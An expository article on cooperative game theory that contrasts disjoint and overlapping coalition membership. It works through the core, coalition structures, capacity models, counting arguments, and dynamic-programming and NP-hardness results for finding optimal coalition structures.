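# One coalition or several: disjoint and overlapping membership in cooperative games

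## What it means to belong to one coalition or to several

Cooperative game theory studies which groups form among decision makers who can make binding agreements, and how the members of a group share what they earn together. Its basic mathematical object, a function that assigns a value to every possible group, goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's work of 1944. In most models, each decision maker joins exactly one group, so an outcome divides everyone into separate groups.

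That rule fits some cases much better than others. A robot cannot be in two places at once, as Chalkiadakis, Elkind and colleagues (2009) point out in *Stability of Overlapping Coalitions*, so teams of robots that have to move around are separate. But a server can run several computations in parallel, a software engineer can work on two assignments in the same week, and an investor can put money into several start-ups. Since the 1990s, a smaller literature has dropped the rule and let players divide time, money or effort among several groups. Players can often earn more that way, but there are many more possible arrangements to consider. Overlapping membership also raises a question that hardly comes up in the older theory, which is what happens in a player's other groups when he leaves one of them.

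### The basic terms

*Computational Coalition Formation*, a textbook chapter by Elkind, Rahwan and Jennings, uses a small example about ice cream that can illustrate all the definitions.

A *player* is a decision maker who can work with others. Here the players are Charlie, who has $3, Marcie, who has $4, and Pattie, who has $5. Ice cream comes in tubs of 500 grams for $7, 750 grams for $9 and 1,000 grams for $11. The children want ice cream and don't care about leftover money.

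A *coalition* is a group of players working together, such as Marcie and Pattie with their $9. The *characteristic function*, v, gives the value that each coalition can earn. No child can afford a tub alone, so v is 0 for each child. It is 500 for Charlie and Marcie, 500 for Charlie and Pattie, 750 for Marcie and Pattie, and 1,000 for all three.

A *disjoint structure* divides the players into coalitions so that each player belongs to exactly one. For example, Marcie and Pattie can form one coalition and Charlie another, which gives a *total value* of 750 + 0 = 750 grams. A *payoff division* specifies what each player gets, such as 350 grams for Marcie, 400 for Pattie and nothing for Charlie. Theorists usually require that each player gets at least as much as they could earn alone.

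A game is *superadditive* if two separate coalitions never lose by merging, meaning that v(S ∪ T) ≥ v(S) + v(T) whenever S and T have no member in common. The ice cream game is superadditive. For instance, when Charlie joins the other two, the value goes from 750 to 1,000. In such a game, the players can start from any disjoint structure and merge its coalitions one after another without losing anything. The coalition of all players, called the grand coalition, therefore earns at least as much as any other disjoint structure.

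The *core* is the set of outcomes from which no group of players can deviate and make all its members better off. For disjoint structures, an outcome is in the core exactly when the payoffs of each coalition's members add up to at least v of that coalition. If the three children buy the big tub, a division into 250 grams for Charlie, 350 for Marcie and 400 for Pattie is in the core, because no pair could buy more than it receives. Dividing it into 400, 300 and 300 is not, because Marcie and Pattie would get 600 grams between them but could buy 750 by themselves.

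Some games have an empty core. Elkind and colleagues give an example with three players, in which a single player earns 0 and any two players, or all three together, earn 1. However the players divide the 1, one of them gets at least a third. The other two get at most two thirds between them, so they can do better by leaving and earning 1 together.

### Why anyone studies outcomes with several coalitions

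If merging never hurts, it is not obvious why players should be divided into separate coalitions. The standard treatment of such divisions is Aumann and Drèze's *Cooperative Games with Coalition Structures* (1974). They add to an ordinary game a division of the players into coalitions B₁, …, Bₚ, and require the payoffs inside each Bₖ to add up to exactly v(Bₖ), so that the members of a coalition share everything it earns, and only among themselves. Aumann and Drèze picture the players going to business lunches in separate groups, with each group negotiating over what it would earn if it formed. People at one table can still mention what they could get by joining with someone at another, so coalitions that cut across the tables affect the bargaining even though they never form.

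Traditional explanations for why players form separate coalitions were that some people cannot communicate, that antitrust law forbids some combinations, or that family, patriotism or profession ties people together. Aumann and Drèze (1974) reject all of these as direct explanations. If the law forbids a coalition, its would-be members cannot credibly threaten to form it, so it should drop out of the bargaining. The same applies to a coalition whose members cannot communicate. In the usual account of personal ties, people choose their partners out of loyalty and then abandon them for any material gain, which Aumann and Drèze think undervalues loyalty. Chalkiadakis, Elkind and colleagues (2010), in *Cooperative Games with Overlapping Coalitions*, later cited the 1974 paper for communication problems and legal bans as reasons in their own right, although Aumann and Drèze do not quite argue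 this.

Aumann and Drèze do include these obstacles among the reasons a game may fail to be superadditive. Acting together can be costly, illegal or unpleasant, and then v should reflect that. It can also change how people behave. Two independent farmers who merge and share the proceeds may each work with less care, so the joint farm may produce less than the two farms did, even with a better division of labour. When merging loses value, several coalitions can earn more than one big one, so it is not puzzling that players form a coalition structure. *Coalitional Control* (2025), which applies cooperative games to control engineering, goes further and states that the grand coalition is seldom the best arrangement where forming a coalition has a cost.

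Superadditive games need a different argument. The groups may reflect important considerations that the players cannot measure, cannot communicate credibly, or deliberately keep out of the bargaining. In Aumann and Drèze's example, American universities could probably hire every professor in Israel at a considerably higher salary, but the professors stay because they prefer to live in their own country. One could put a price on that preference and include it in v, but then the professors most attached to their country would have the weakest threat to leave and would end up with the lowest pay. Everyone concerned might agree that salaries should not be set that way. Treating countries as a fixed structure keeps the preference out of the salary negotiations.

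Another argument, which Aumann and Drèze credit to Michael Maschler, concerns the framework of the bargaining. Suppose a single player earns 0, any two earn 8, and all three earn 9. If players 1 and 2 happen to meet without player 3, they will quickly agree on 4 each. Inviting player 3 would raise the total to 9, but the natural division would then be 3 each. They also won't want to offer him ½ to join, because once he is part of the bargaining he can press for more. The pair therefore forms, and the extra unit that all three could have earned together is lost.

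The pair in this last case would not last by the standard of the core, which is a reason to take the case less seriously. Player 3 has nothing, so he can offer player 1 five of the eight units they would earn together, and both would gain. No other outcome is in the core either. A core outcome would have to give every pair at least 8, so the payoffs would have to total at least 12, but the players can earn at most 9.

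More generally, a disjoint structure can be part of a core outcome only if no other disjoint structure has a higher total value. In a core outcome, the members of each coalition in a highest-value structure must together receive at least that coalition's value, or they would deviate. All payoffs therefore add up to at least the highest total value, and the players can receive that much only if their own structure earns it. Maschler's lunch explains how a wasteful structure might form, but gives no reason to think it is stable.

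### Three ways to let a player join several coalitions

The simplest change is to keep membership all-or-nothing and cap the number of coalitions a player may join. *Offline Learning of Nash Stable Coalition Structures with Possibly Overlapping Coalitions* (Cohen, 2026) uses this approach with k candidate coalitions, which can be thought of as k rooms in a consulting firm. Each consultant picks which rooms to enter, and if everybody may pick only one, the coalitions are disjoint. A consultant's payoff is the sum of what he gets from his colleagues in each of his rooms, and no money changes hands. Entering a second room takes nothing away from the first, which is the approach's main limitation when players contribute time or money.

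The second approach gives each player a *capacity*, such as 40 working hours, to divide among coalitions. Hours spent on one project are then unavailable for others. Chalkiadakis and colleagues mention caps as an alternative but build their theory on capacities. They scale every player's capacity to 1 and describe a coalition by a vector r = (r₁, …, rₙ), where rⱼ is the fraction of player j's capacity devoted to that coalition. The characteristic function assigns a value to every such vector, with v(0, …, 0) = 0. An ordinary coalition is the special case in which every fraction is 0 or 1.

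An *overlapping structure* is a finite list of these vectors in which no player's fractions add up to more than 1. It is a list because the same coalition can occur twice, for instance when the same people do the same job twice. Suppose construction company 1 puts 25% of its resources into a university campus and 75% into a hospital, while company 2 puts in 67% and 33%. The structure consists of the vectors (0.25, 0.67) and (0.75, 0.33), and its total value is the value of the campus plus the value of the hospital. Aumann and Drèze's rule still applies to each coalition. The contributors to the campus share what it earns in any proportion they like, and a company that put nothing into it gets nothing from it.

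Zick, Chalkiadakis and colleagues (2014), in *Cooperative Games with Overlapping Coalitions: Charting the Tractability Frontier*, use whole numbers instead of fractions. Player i has Wᵢ units and puts a whole number of them into each coalition. If every player has one unit, nobody can split it, and the model reduces to Aumann and Drèze's older one.

The third approach, fuzzy games, is older and looks almost the same formally, but its outcomes differ. In Aubin's *Cooperative Fuzzy Games* (1981), each player has a rate of participation between 0 and 1, and v assigns a worth to every vector of rates. The players always end up in the grand coalition, and an outcome is just a list of payoffs, one for each player. If a player considers joining a coalition at a rate of 0.4, the model does not record which other coalitions might use the remaining 0.6. Riday, Shajalal and Stevens (2026) make the same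 distinction in *A Characterized Softmax for Distributing Standing Across Multiple Affiliations*, where graded participation concerns a single coalition and does not describe how one player's membership splits across several. Aubin also defined a core for these games, which assumes that deviators are treated more generously than in any of the cores for overlapping structures.

In 2010, Chalkiadakis and colleagues wrote that the fuzzy games literature did not deal with coalition structures at all. Wang, Huang and colleagues have since combined the two in *Core of cooperative fuzzy games with coalition structures* (2025). Still, most of the work on finding and stabilising overlapping structures has used the capacity model.

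Much of that work uses one family of examples, the *threshold task games*. Each player has a capacity, and each type of task has a threshold and a fixed value. A coalition whose pooled capacity reaches the threshold can complete the task and earn its value. A coalition does only the most valuable task it can complete, and earns 0 if it can complete none. There are unlimited tasks of each type, so two coalitions can both do a task of the same type. These games are convenient for comparing disjoint and overlapping membership because they can be played either with disjoint coalitions or with players splitting their capacity among several.

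### How hard a problem is

Such comparisons often depend on how much computation answering a question takes. Theorists call an algorithm fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.

Finding out whether the players can form a structure worth at least K may take a long search, but anyone can check a proposed structure by adding up its values. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions whose "yes" answers can be checked quickly in this way. A problem is *NP-hard* if a fast algorithm for it would yield fast algorithms for everything in NP. Nobody has found a fast algorithm for an NP-hard problem or proved that none exists. Whether one exists is the P versus NP question, which has been open since 1971 and was still open in late November 2026, when Maier (2026) described a public attempt on it in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*.

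For questions about the core, the "no" answers are usually the ones that are quick to check. Showing that an outcome is *not* in the core takes only one group and a deviation that makes its members better off. Showing that it is in the core means ruling out such a deviation for every group, and there may be no short way to do that. Questions whose "no" answers are quick to check make up the class coNP, and a question in this class is *coNP-complete* if it is at least as hard as every other question in it. For practical purposes, coNP-completeness is as serious an obstacle as NP-hardness.

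The bad news is sometimes milder than it sounds, because the size of a number and its length are different things. Suppose the children have b dollars and want as much ice cream as possible, in as many tubs as they like. Write U(b) for the best amount. It is 0 below $7, and above that

U(b) = max{500 + U(b − 7), 750 + U(b − 9), 1,000 + U(b − 11)},

where one leaves out any tub that costs more than b. With $16 the three options come to 500 + 750, 750 + 500 and 1,000 + 0, so the answer is 1,250 grams. Computer scientists call the general problem, with any list of prices and sizes, unbounded knapsack, and it is NP-hard. But the formula lets one fill in a table dollar by dollar, and for $16 the table has 16 entries. For a budget with seven digits it has millions, and every further digit multiplies the work by ten. Such an algorithm is *pseudo-polynomial*: fast when the numbers in the input are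 small, possibly slow when they are very large.

Other problems stay hard even when all the numbers are small. These are called *strongly* NP-hard or strongly coNP-complete. One example is dividing a list of numbers into groups of three with equal sums, which is hard because there are so many ways to form the groups. Papers often describe such problems as hard even when the numbers are written "in unary", meaning as tally marks, so that a number's length equals its value.

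### One task or a pool of projects

Whether belonging to several coalitions can raise the total value depends on how a coalition is defined. Suppose the children's savings are now $5 for Charlie, $5 for Marcie and $6 for Pattie. The value of the coalition of all three depends on that definition.

The textbook ice cream example treats a coalition as a pool of money. In a variant where Charlie and Marcie have $8 each, Elkind and colleagues give the pair a value of 1,250 grams, because $16 buys a small tub and a medium one. Splitting one's savings between coalitions is pointless in such a game, because the grand coalition can already make every purchase that its members could make in separate coalitions.

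If each coalition now makes only one purchase, the example becomes a threshold task game with thresholds of 7, 9 and 11 and values of 500, 750 and 1,000. All three children together can get at most 1,000 grams, by buying the largest tub. No other disjoint structure does better. Pattie and either of the others have $11, which also buys the large tub, but the remaining child gets nothing. If the children can split their savings, Charlie's $5 and $2 of Marcie's buy the small tub, while Marcie's other $3 and Pattie's $6 buy the medium one. The total is again 1,250 grams, but now only an overlapping structure can reach it.

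Let v\*(N) be the highest total the players can reach with any structure, including overlapping ones. If the grand coalition's value equals v\*(N), overlap adds nothing to the total. If a coalition can do only one task, the best disjoint structure may fall short of v\*(N), and overlap can add the difference.

Superadditivity does not rule out a shortfall. In the one-tub game, single children earn 0, the pairs earn 750, 1,000 and 1,000, and all three earn 1,000. No merger of separate coalitions reduces their total earnings, so the game is superadditive. But the definition covers only coalitions with no members in common, not two coalitions that both include Marcie. Chalkiadakis and colleagues give a three-player game, also superadditive in its disjoint form, in which overlap doubles the total.

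Chalkiadakis and colleagues consider avoiding overlapping structures by always treating a coalition as a pool and redefining v as the best total that its members' contributions can earn across all tasks. They object that the outcome would then no longer show who works on what. That information is needed when a player wants to leave one task and stay on another. The redefinition also makes a coalition's value harder to compute in a threshold task game. Under the original definition, it is enough to add up the members' contributions and pick the best task they can complete, but the redefinition requires solving an unbounded knapsack problem.

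## Why one coalition per player makes the problem smaller

However one defines the value of a coalition, one still has to find the structure with the highest total value. Limiting each player to one coalition leaves far fewer structures to consider, fewer values to write down and a simpler record of who earns what, but the problem is still hard.

### Counting the structures

Three players have five disjoint structures. They can all work together, one of three pairs can form while the third player stays alone, or everybody can stay alone. For larger numbers it helps to add players one at a time. Sandholm, Larson and colleagues (1999), in *Coalition structure generation with worst case guarantees*, write Z(n, i) for the number of structures in which n players form exactly i coalitions, and use the formula

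Z(n, i) = i · Z(n − 1, i) + Z(n − 1, i − 1).

The last player can join any of i existing coalitions, which gives the first term, or start a new one, which gives the second. Four players have 1 + 7 + 6 + 1 = 15 structures, and five players have 1 + 15 + 25 + 10 + 1 = 52. These totals, called the Bell numbers, reach 115,975 for ten players and about 52 trillion for twenty. Sandholm and colleagues put the practical limit for listing all the structures at around 15 players.

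Now suppose that membership is still all-or-nothing but players can join as many coalitions as they like. A structure is then any family of distinct coalitions that leaves nobody out. Three players have seven possible coalitions, and each of these may or may not form, so there are 2⁷ = 128 families. Some of them leave out a player. For each player, 2³ = 8 families use only the three coalitions that the other two can form, so one subtracts 3 · 8. That subtracts the families that leave out two players twice, so one adds back 3 · 2. The empty family, which leaves out everyone, still needs a correction of −1:

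128 − 24 + 6 − 1 = 109.

The principle of inclusion and exclusion gives the number of families for n players as the sum of (−1)ᵏ · C(n, k) · 2^(2^(n−k) − 1) over k = 0, …, n, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose the k players left out. The entry *Number of ways to cover an n-set* in OEIS, an online encyclopedia of integer sequences, lists the same counts.

| Players | Disjoint structures | Families of distinct coalitions that cover everyone |
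| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 5 | 109 |
| 4 | 15 | 32,297 |
| 5 | 52 | 2,147,321,017 |

The last column includes families in which a player joins every coalition that could include him, which few people would have time to do. If each of three players can join at most two coalitions, the number of families falls to 40. But the column undercounts the possibilities in the capacity model, because it leaves out differences in how much each member contributes and cases where the same coalition forms twice.

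If players can divide their contributions freely, even two players have infinitely many structures, and there may be no best one. Suppose a single player tires of long tasks, so a fraction r of his time is worth v(r) = r(1 − r) on one task. If he spends all his time on one task, he earns 0. If he divides it equally among m tasks, he earns m · (1/m) · (1 − 1/m) = 1 − 1/m, which is ½ for two tasks and ¾ for four. His total is always below 1, since it equals the sum of his fractions minus the sum of their squares. But he can get as close to 1 as he likes by dividing his time equally among more tasks, so every structure has a better one. With v(r) = √r, the total for m equal shares would be √m, which has no upper limit.

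Disjoint structures never have this problem, because there are finitely many of them, so at least one has the largest total. Overlapping structures avoid it too if capacity comes in whole units. Every coalition that does anything then uses at least one unit, so there can't be more such coalitions than units.

### Writing down the values

The rule also shortens the description of the game. A complete list of the values of v for n players has 2ⁿ entries, including the 0 for the empty coalition. If player i has Wᵢ indivisible units, he can put anything from 0 to Wᵢ of them into a coalition, which gives him Wᵢ + 1 choices. The list then has (W₁ + 1) · (W₂ + 1) · … · (Wₙ + 1) entries, which equals 2ⁿ when each player has one unit.

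For the children with $5, $5 and $6, the disjoint game needs 8 values, and the game in which they can split their savings in whole dollars needs 6 · 6 · 7 = 252. For ten people with 40 working hours each, the disjoint game needs 1,024 values, and the game in which they can split their time in whole hours needs about 13 million billion. If hours are freely divisible, no finite list can hold all the values. Zick and colleagues raise this concern about the more general model.

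Leaving out coalitions that look unpromising isn't a safe way to shorten the list. Sandholm and colleagues point out that a single missing coalition could be worth arbitrarily more than all the others. A better way to shorten it is to describe v by a rule. A threshold task game, for example, needs only each player's capacity and the threshold and value of each type of task. Chalkiadakis and colleagues introduced these games partly because listing a value for every partial coalition is even harder than listing one for every group.

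### Finding the best disjoint structure

Going through the disjoint structures one by one repeats a lot of work. In a game with ten players, the coalition {1, 2, 3} occurs in 877 structures, one for each way to divide the other seven players. Dynamic programming avoids this repetition by finding the best division of each group once and storing the result. *A Hybrid Exact Algorithm for Complete Set Partitioning* (Michalak, Rahwan and colleagues, 2015) traces the method to D. Y. Yeh. Other researchers rediscovered it for auctions in which people bid on bundles of goods and the seller has to divide the goods into the bundles that bring in the most money.

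Let f(S) be the highest total that the players in S can earn by dividing themselves into disjoint coalitions. They either stay together or separate into two parts, T and the rest of S, and then each part divides itself as well as it can:

f(S) = max{v(S), f(T) + f(S without T)},

where T runs over all the non-empty proper subsets of S. One starts with single players, for whom f and v are the same, and continues with pairs, triples and so on.

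Take four players who earn 3 each alone. The pairs have different values, every triple earns 11, and all four together earn 14.

| Group S | v(S) | Best split into two parts | f(S) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| {1, 2} | 9 | 3 + 3 = 6 | 9 |
| {1, 3} | 9 | 3 + 3 = 6 | 9 |
| {1, 4} | 6 | 3 + 3 = 6 | 6 |
| {2, 3} | 6 | 3 + 3 = 6 | 6 |
| {2, 4} | 5 | 3 + 3 = 6 | 6 |
| {3, 4} | 7 | 3 + 3 = 6 | 7 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 11 | {1, 2} and {3}: 9 + 3 = 12 | 12 |
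| {1, 2, 4} | 11 | {1, 2} and {4}: 9 + 3 = 12 | 12 |
| {1, 3, 4} | 11 | {1, 3} and {4}: 9 + 3 = 12 | 12 |
| {2, 3, 4} | 11 | {2} and {3, 4}: 3 + 7 = 10 | 11 |
| {1, 2, 3, 4} | 14 | {1, 2} and {3, 4}: 9 + 7 = 16 | 16 |

The highest total is 16. Reading the table backwards gives the structure that achieves it. The full group splits into {1, 2} and {3, 4}, and neither pair gains by splitting further. Forming the most valuable pair first would be unreliable here, because {1, 3} is also worth 9, but choosing it leaves players 2 and 4 to add only 6, for a total of 15.

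The formula depends on the one-coalition rule. Once the members of T work only with each other, nothing they do affects what the rest of S can earn, so the best totals for the two groups can be added. If players could split their capacity, the calculation would also have to include how much capacity each player had left.

The method takes about 3ⁿ steps because, for any choice of S and T, each player is in T, in S but outside T, or outside S. Each split occurs twice among these combinations, since swapping T with the rest of S gives the same split. Removing the duplicates and the splits with an empty part leaves (3ⁿ − 2ⁿ⁺¹ + 1)/2 splits. For four players that is 25, which is more than the 15 structures, so the method saves nothing. From eight players on there are fewer splits than structures (3,025 against 4,140), and for twenty players there are about 1.7 billion splits against 52 trillion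 structures.

### The disjoint problem is NP-hard too

Finding the best disjoint structure is NP-hard in general. The dynamic program takes 3ⁿ steps, which is about the 1.585th power of the input's length if the input lists all 2ⁿ values. Its running time is therefore polynomial in the input's length, but only because that length grows exponentially with the number of players.

The problem becomes hard when the input is shorter. Sandholm and colleagues consider an input that lists the values of some coalitions and takes all the others to be worth 0. They start from set packing, the known NP-hard problem of deciding whether a given collection of sets contains q sets with no members in common. They treat the elements as players and give each set in the collection a value of 1. The players can then form a disjoint structure worth at least q exactly when the collection contains q such sets. A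 fast algorithm for finding the best structure would therefore also solve set packing.

Accepting a somewhat worse structure doesn't make the problem much easier. If the input lists z coalitions, forming only the most valuable one earns at least 1/z of the highest possible total, because the best structure can contain at most z coalitions with a positive value. Sandholm and colleagues report that no fast algorithm can guarantee a much larger share, meaning 1/z^(1−ε) for any fixed ε > 0, unless fast randomised algorithms exist for every problem in NP.

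Finding a best coalition structure is generally hard even before players are allowed several memberships. The main exception is superadditive games, where the grand coalition is a best disjoint structure, so no search is necessary.

### Stopping early with a guarantee

An *anytime* algorithm can stop at any moment and return the best structure it has found so far. Sandholm and colleagues asked how many structures such an algorithm must examine before it can guarantee anything about the result. They assumed that no coalition has a negative value and that the algorithm learns values only by examining structures.

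With n players, examining the grand coalition and every division into two coalitions, 2ⁿ⁻¹ structures in all, is enough to find one that earns at least 1/n of the highest possible total. Together, these structures contain every possible coalition, so the best of them earns at least as much as the most valuable coalition. The optimal structure has at most n coalitions, each worth no more than the most valuable one, so its total is at most n times that coalition's value. No other selection of 2ⁿ⁻¹ or fewer structures gives any guarantee, because it would miss some coalition, and that coalition could be worth arbitrarily much.

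For twenty players this means examining about one structure in a hundred million, which is still 524,288 structures. Examining one more, the structure in which every player is alone, improves the guarantee from 1/n to about 2/n. The single players in the best structure can then be counted together as one item, because their joint earnings are at most the value of that additional structure. Every other coalition in the best structure has at least two members, so there are at most n/2 items to add up, rounded up if n is odd.

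After this the guarantee improves slowly. To bring it to about 3/n, the algorithm has to search all the structures with n − 1 coalitions and then all those with n − 2. *Minimum Search to Establish Worst-Case Guarantees in Coalition Structure Generation* (Rahwan et al.) later gave the smallest search needed for every other guarantee.

These guarantees describe the worst case, and an actual search may do much better. In the four-player game, the first eight structures include the best one, worth 16. But at that point the guarantee only shows that no structure is worth more than 4 · 16 = 64. Examining the four single players lowers this limit to 32.

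### Faster exact methods

Using the values of individual coalitions can give much closer limits. The IP algorithm, which Michalak and colleagues describe in detail, groups structures by the sizes of their coalitions. For each group, it adds up the highest value of any coalition of each size, which gives an upper limit on the value of any structure in that group.

In the four-player game, the highest values are 3 for a single player, 9 for a pair, 11 for a triple and 14 for all four. Two pairs can therefore earn at most 18. The limit is 15 for a pair and two single players, 14 for a triple and a single player, 14 for the grand coalition and 12 for four single players. Once the algorithm has found the two pairs worth 16, it can discard every other group of structures and examine only the three ways to form two pairs.

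How well this works depends on the values. IP was often much faster than the dynamic program in tests on random values, but Michalak and colleagues describe games in which it has to search everything and can take far longer. Their algorithm, ODP-IP, runs the two methods side by side and uses the dynamic program's results to speed up the search. It needs at most about 3ⁿ steps and can return a structure at any time. Its dynamic program does only a third of the original work, because many splits are unnecessary.

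In theory, the method in *Set Partitioning via Inclusion–Exclusion* (Björklund, Husfeldt and Koivisto, 2009) reduces the main factor in the running time from 3ⁿ to 2ⁿ. It replaces each coalition's value v with βᵛ, where β is a large number. Multiplying these powers for all the coalitions in a structure gives β raised to the structure's total value. If β is large enough, the sum of these products over all structures determines the highest total, much as the number of digits in a decimal number determines its highest power of ten.

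Inclusion-exclusion computes this sum without listing the structures. It starts with all lists of k coalitions whose sizes add up to n, including lists with overlapping coalitions. For each set X of players, it adds up the products for the lists that contain no player from X, then combines these totals with alternating signs, as in the count of 109 families. The lists that leave out any player cancel. In the remaining lists, every player appears and the sizes add up to n, so no player can appear twice and the coalitions must be disjoint.

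The drawback is that the method uses very large numbers. For the four players above, Björklund and colleagues' choice of β is 4⁴ + 1 = 257, and the sum used to find the answer, 16, has 40 digits. The method also requires whole-number values, and its running time grows roughly in proportion to the largest of them. When Michalak and colleagues implemented it, the arithmetic was so slow that solving a 15-player problem took more than five months. ODP-IP took 0.01 seconds on its worst case of that size. The method was supposed to be faster, but its running time in their tests grew like 6ⁿ.

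*Subspace-Focused Search Method for Optimal Coalition Structure Generation* (Taguelmimt, Aknine and colleagues, 2026) makes the dynamic program itself faster by choosing in advance which sizes of coalition to split. With four players, it is enough to split the full group and the pairs. A structure such as {1, 2}, {3}, {4} can still be reached by splitting the full group into {1, 2} and {3, 4}, then splitting {3, 4}. Skipping the triples reduces the number of splits from 25 to 13. For larger games, the paper's algorithm, SEFAR, runs several such selections in parallel, which together reach every structure.

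On a server with 256 GB of memory, SEFAR took at most 1 second for 20 players and 7.9 seconds for 22. ODP, the dynamic program inside ODP-IP, took 2.2 and 19.8 seconds. The full ODP-IP was faster than SEFAR for one of the nine ways of generating random values and about as fast for another. Taguelmimt and colleagues didn't test SEFAR against the exact solvers that several of them had published in 2023 and 2024, so the results don't show which current method is fastest.

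None of this changes the growth rate much in practice. At a billion splits per second, the plain dynamic program would need a little over a day for 30 players and about 190 years for 40. The list of values for 40 players would itself have a trillion entries. People with larger problems have to use special features of their game, or heuristics that may not find the best structure.

### One income per player

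The one-coalition rule also simplifies payoffs. In a disjoint structure, each player has one source of income, so one number per player is enough to record who gets what from which coalition. When coalitions overlap, a player's total doesn't show how much came from each coalition, so Zick and colleagues record a separate list of payoffs for each one. With twenty players and eight coalitions, this can take up to 160 numbers.

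Suppose the two construction companies from the previous section earn 10 from the campus and 20 from the hospital. Company 1 could get 4 from the campus and 12 from the hospital, which leaves 6 and 8 for company 2. Or company 1 could get 8 from each project, which leaves 2 and 12 for company 2. The totals are 16 and 14 both times, but if company 2 abandons the campus, it gives up 6 in the first case and only 2 in the second. This difference can't arise in a disjoint structure, because a player who leaves its only coalition gives up its whole income.

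Overlapping membership complicates even the requirement that players get at least what they could earn alone. With disjoint coalitions, that amount is just v of the single player. If a player can split their capacity, it is the highest total they could earn from several one-member coalitions, and finding it in a threshold task game means solving an unbounded knapsack problem.

### Ranking groups instead of bundles of groups

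Sometimes the members of a coalition have nothing to share out. Elkind and colleagues give the example of researchers from different universities who write a paper together. Each gets credit towards promotion from his own university and can't pass it on to the others. A *hedonic game* is a simple model for such cases. It has no payments, and each player ranks the coalitions he could belong to based only on who else is in them.

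A hedonic game can still lack a stable structure. Suppose each of three players likes being in a pair best, being in a group of three next, and being alone least. Player 1 would rather be with 2 than with 3, player 2 would rather be with 3 than with 1, and player 3 would rather be with 1 than with 2. If 1 and 2 form a pair, player 2 prefers to leave with player 3, who is alone. Once 2 and 3 are a pair, player 3 prefers to leave with player 1, and once 3 and 1 are a pair, player 1 prefers to go back to player 2. If all three are together or all are alone, any two of them would rather form a pair.

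When each player joins exactly one coalition, it is easy to state what he wants. With n players, he ranks the 2ⁿ⁻¹ coalitions he could belong to, including the one in which he is alone. That is 4 coalitions with three players and 16 with five. If he can join any number of coalitions at once, he has to rank bundles of them. There are 2⁴ − 1 = 15 non-empty bundles with three players and 2¹⁶ − 1 = 65,535 with five.

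Cohen's model, in which consultants can enter several rooms, avoids such long rankings by adding up what a consultant gets in each room, so the value of every bundle follows from the values of single groups. But this leaves out preferences that depend on the combination. For example, someone might enjoy singing in either of two choirs but not want to sing in both.

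## Finding the best structure when players can join several coalitions

When players can split their capacity among coalitions, a search for the best structure has to track how much capacity each player has left. With a few players and small capacities, this takes more computation but is otherwise no harder. With many players, some problems that are easy for disjoint coalitions become NP-hard, even if no coalition has more than two members.

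Much of what theorists know about finding the best structure comes from the discrete model, in which player i has Wᵢ indivisible units. A coalition earns v(c) if the players put c = (c₁, …, cₙ) units into it. Zick, Chalkiadakis and Elkind (2012) proposed the model in *Overlapping Coalition Formation Games*. A longer paper, with Evangelos Markakis as a fourth author, appeared as a preprint in 2014 and in a journal in 2019.

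### Keeping track of leftover capacity

Let v\*(c) be the highest total the players can earn when they have c₁, …, cₙ units left. They can put everything into one coalition, or they can form a smaller coalition d and then do as well as possible with the remainder:

v\*(c) = max{v(c), v(d) + v\*(c − d)},

where d runs over all the non-empty coalitions that use no more than c, except c itself. As in the dynamic program for disjoint structures, one works upwards from the smallest cases.

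In this example, two players have two days each. The table lists what each combination of days earns in a single coalition and the best total the formula gives.

| Days left (player 1, player 2) | Value as one coalition | Best total | Best structure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | one coalition |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | one coalition |
| (2, 0) | 3 | 3 | one coalition |
| (0, 2) | 2 | 2 | one coalition |
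| (1, 1) | 4 | 4 | one coalition |
| (2, 1) | 6 | 6 | one coalition |
| (1, 2) | 4 | 5 | (1, 1) and (0, 1) |
| (2, 2) | 7 | 8 | (1, 1) twice |

If each player had to put both days into a single coalition, they would earn 7 together or 3 + 2 = 5 apart. They earn 8 by doing the same one-day job twice.

To see how much work this takes, consider one player with W units. If the player has c units left, it has c + 1 choices for how many to use now. Adding these up for c = 0, …, W gives (W + 1)(W + 2)/2 combinations. With n players, the formula therefore compares about ((W + 1)(W + 2)/2)ⁿ pairs of c and d.

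| Units per player | Factor for each player | Pairs for ten players |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 | 59,049 |
| 2 | 6 | 60,466,176 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 billion |
| 40 | 861 | about 2 × 10²⁹ |

The first row is the same 3ⁿ as in the program for disjoint coalitions. Ten players with three units each require about as much computation as 21 players who can each join only one coalition.

One could also treat every unit as a separate player and run the disjoint program on the units. Each unit would then multiply the work by 3, so a player with three units would multiply it by 27 instead of 10. The formula requires less work because a player's units are interchangeable, so it only has to record how many are left.

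The number of comparisons grows exponentially with the number of players but only polynomially with their capacity. Two people with 40 hours each need 741,321 comparisons, which a computer can do easily, and three need 638 million. The method is only pseudo-polynomial, because the count grows with the capacity itself rather than with the number of digits needed to write it. Zick and colleagues point out that a fast algorithm is unlikely even for one player if a short rule gives the values, because the problem then includes unbounded knapsack.

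### Many players who work in pairs

With a hundred players, the table of leftover capacities is far too large to fill in, so we need to restrict the game. A natural restriction is that coalitions of more than two players earn nothing. Ten people with 40 hours each form 45 pairs, and each pair can combine its hours in 41 · 41 ways, so describing the game takes at most 75,645 values instead of 13 million billion.

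When everybody has one unit, the best structure is also easy to find. If all the players start alone, pairing i with j changes the total by v({i, j}) − v({i}) − v({j}). Choosing the pairs that add the most in total, with no player in more than one pair, is the maximum-weight matching problem, for which Jack Edmonds published a fast algorithm in 1965. In the four-player game of the disjoint program, where single players earn 3 each, pairing 1 with 2 adds 3 and pairing 3 with 4 adds 1. No other matching adds more than 3, so the best total is 12 + 4 = 16.

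With up to three units per player, the same problem is NP-complete. Zick and colleagues prove this using exact cover by 3-sets, the problem of deciding whether some sets from a list of three-element sets together contain every element exactly once.

The construction turns each set into a player with three units and each element into a player with one. The set players are like consultants with three free days, and the element players are like clients with one. A consultant and a client who belongs to her set can spend a day together and earn 2. A consultant can also spend all three days on a project of her own and earn 5, and nothing else earns anything.

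A consultant with three clients brings in 6, which is 1 more than her own project earns. With two clients she brings in only 4. With t sets and 3ℓ elements, the total is therefore at most 5t, plus 1 for each consultant who has three clients. Each client has only one day, so two such consultants cannot share a client, and their sets have no element in common. At most ℓ consultants can therefore have three clients, and exactly ℓ do only if their sets cover all the elements. The players can earn 5t + ℓ exactly when an exact cover exists, so a fast algorithm for finding the best structure would also solve the covering problem.

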